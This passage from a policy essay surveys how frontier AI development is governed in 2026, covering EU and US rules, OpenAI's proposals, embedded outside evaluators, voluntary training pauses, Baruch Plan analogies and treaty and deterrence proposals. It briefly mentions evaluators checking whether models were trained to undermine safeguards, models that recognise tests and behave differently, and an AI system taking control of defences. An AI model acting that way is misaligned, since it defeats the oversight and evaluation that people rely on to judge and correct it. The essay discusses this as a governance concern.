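Article 14 covers how people use AI systems and doesn't require developers to get permission before training a powerful model. Other parts of the Act cover the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can require a company to withdraw one from the European market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets these rules and California's, covers models it has released but covers models it uses internally only in some cases, even though a model used internally could help to build its successor.

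Federal measures in the United States are weaker. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requesting a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so a company could choose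 a lenient auditor and still comply.

OpenAI has asked for stronger rules than these. Three weeks before the accord, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold.

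InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal does not settle how it would be enforced. The proposal would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, so a threshold based on them would be easy to dispute in court.

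### Outside evaluators

International nuclear inspectors measure material, take samples and seal equipment. They depend on the state's cooperation, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and 2009. The nearest equivalent in AI is a pilot that began on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will use unreleased models, training data and monitoring records to examine whether training encouraged models to undermine safeguards and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information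 or Apollo establishes it independently.

The blogger welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. That seems right, and the published terms give evaluators no power to stop a training run. Unlike nuclear inspectors, evaluators also face the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. In its training guidelines, OpenAI tells staff to watch for this.

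### The pauses of 2026

Some developers have stopped work without any law requiring it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

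In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

These decisions are good evidence that companies can stop despite competition. But OpenAI's pauses came after its safeguards had failed, and the company decided for itself when to resume. It also pointed out that it had paused without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards.

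### A developer that refuses

| Safeguard | State in late 2026 | Enforced or by rule | Could it stop a developer that refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | In force but loosened | Law, partly enforced at the border | Only one that still needs chips |
| Licences built into chips | Proposed | Enforced | Probably, until someone broke the lock |
| Sign-off and safety cases | OpenAI is introducing them | By rule | No |
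| Outside evaluators | Pilot at OpenAI | By contract | No |
| Article 14 | Postponed | By rule, with fines | Not from training a model |
| White House Accord | Signed | Voluntary | No |
| Treaty on superintelligence | Proposed | Depends on its terms | Only if governments acted against it |

Governments already have blunter tools at home. Police with a court order can close a data centre, and a hundred thousand chips are hard to hide. The United States mainly lacks a law that requires developers to ask for permission and gives an official the power to refuse. Congress could pass such a law without waiting for new hardware, but the law would not bind developers in other countries.

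### Lessons from 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The idea came from an earlier report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes. If the authority alone were allowed to run enrichment plants, the existence of any national plant would prove a violation.

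The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. It also rejected Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode in 2021 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone, but that the support may be weak or cynical. They also warned that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role.

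In 2022 Toby Ord published a study of the lessons of the atomic bomb project. The project's history suggests that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone. Scientists in Britain and the United States had pressed for a bomb because they feared Germany would build one. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere close, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

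The Acheson–Lilienthal idea may suit AI better than ordinary inspection does. If only a joint international project could run clusters above a certain size, inspectors would just have to find any other cluster that large, without judging the software inside. This would work only while dangerous models needed large clusters.

### Proposals for a treaty

Rendall and colleagues list several proposals for governing superintelligence, including a worldwide moratorium, an international regulator and a research monopoly modelled on the Baruch Plan. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some research. The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from making the other limits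 useless, but research would be much harder to police than data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which checks whether a country is keeping its promise, from enforcement, which penalises a country for breaking it. They mention economic sanctions as a starting point but find few concrete proposals for enforcement. Even with sanctions, a treaty's limits would still be rules that a country could break.

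Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that comes close to superintelligence. This could stop a developer that refused to comply. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government might attack a data centre because it was mistaken about what was inside, and so risk nuclear war. The policy would then depend on leaders interpreting an ambiguous warning correctly.

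### Would restraint just hand the lead to a rival?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racing objection as a game with illustrative payoffs. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if they both held back.

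They reply that these payoffs leave out the dangers of the race itself, such as war and loss of control. In their revised version, each country gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 3, and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth

3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1.

Holding back is better when *p* is above one in three. The exact threshold means little because only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter. But the calculation shows how verification helps, by giving each country more reason to expect restraint from the other. A government that thinks the danger is small will still see itself as playing the first game. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, though American talk of a race could push it to start.

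### Power, cost and resilience

A licensing system could concentrate power. Whoever decides which companies may train powerful models could favour friends or keep the best systems for the government. Makrehchi thinks AI's most significant risks lie in concentrated control of computing, data and platforms, and OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent concentration of power. The objection is strongest against a single international laboratory. A regulator that can refuse a training run, but cannot use the model itself, has much less power. Courts could review its decisions, and several countries could each hold a veto. An unregulated race could also concentrate power, by leaving one company or government far ahead of everyone else.

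The drawbacks are easier to measure. Monitoring takes computing power, and delays postpone useful medicines as well as dangerous abilities. When safeguards are voluntary, a careful company bears these burdens while its rivals catch up. OpenAI cites this disadvantage as a reason for shared standards, which would remove it. Shared standards would still cause delays, so a regulator would need to set the threshold high enough to exempt ordinary AI.

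Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have powerful models. Rendall and colleagues similarly think it may be more feasible to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders than to limit its abilities. Resilience works even against a developer that ignores every rule. It suits fraud and most hacking, where people can repair the damage and learn from it, but it is much less convincing for a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, or for an AI system that has taken control of the defences.

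Some resilience measures also require permission. A firm that screens DNA orders will not make a dangerous sequence until the customer passes a check. This check comes much later than a licence to train a model, but it would still work if the model's weights leaked. If chip controls are likely to weaken, governments should build these later checks while the controls still work.
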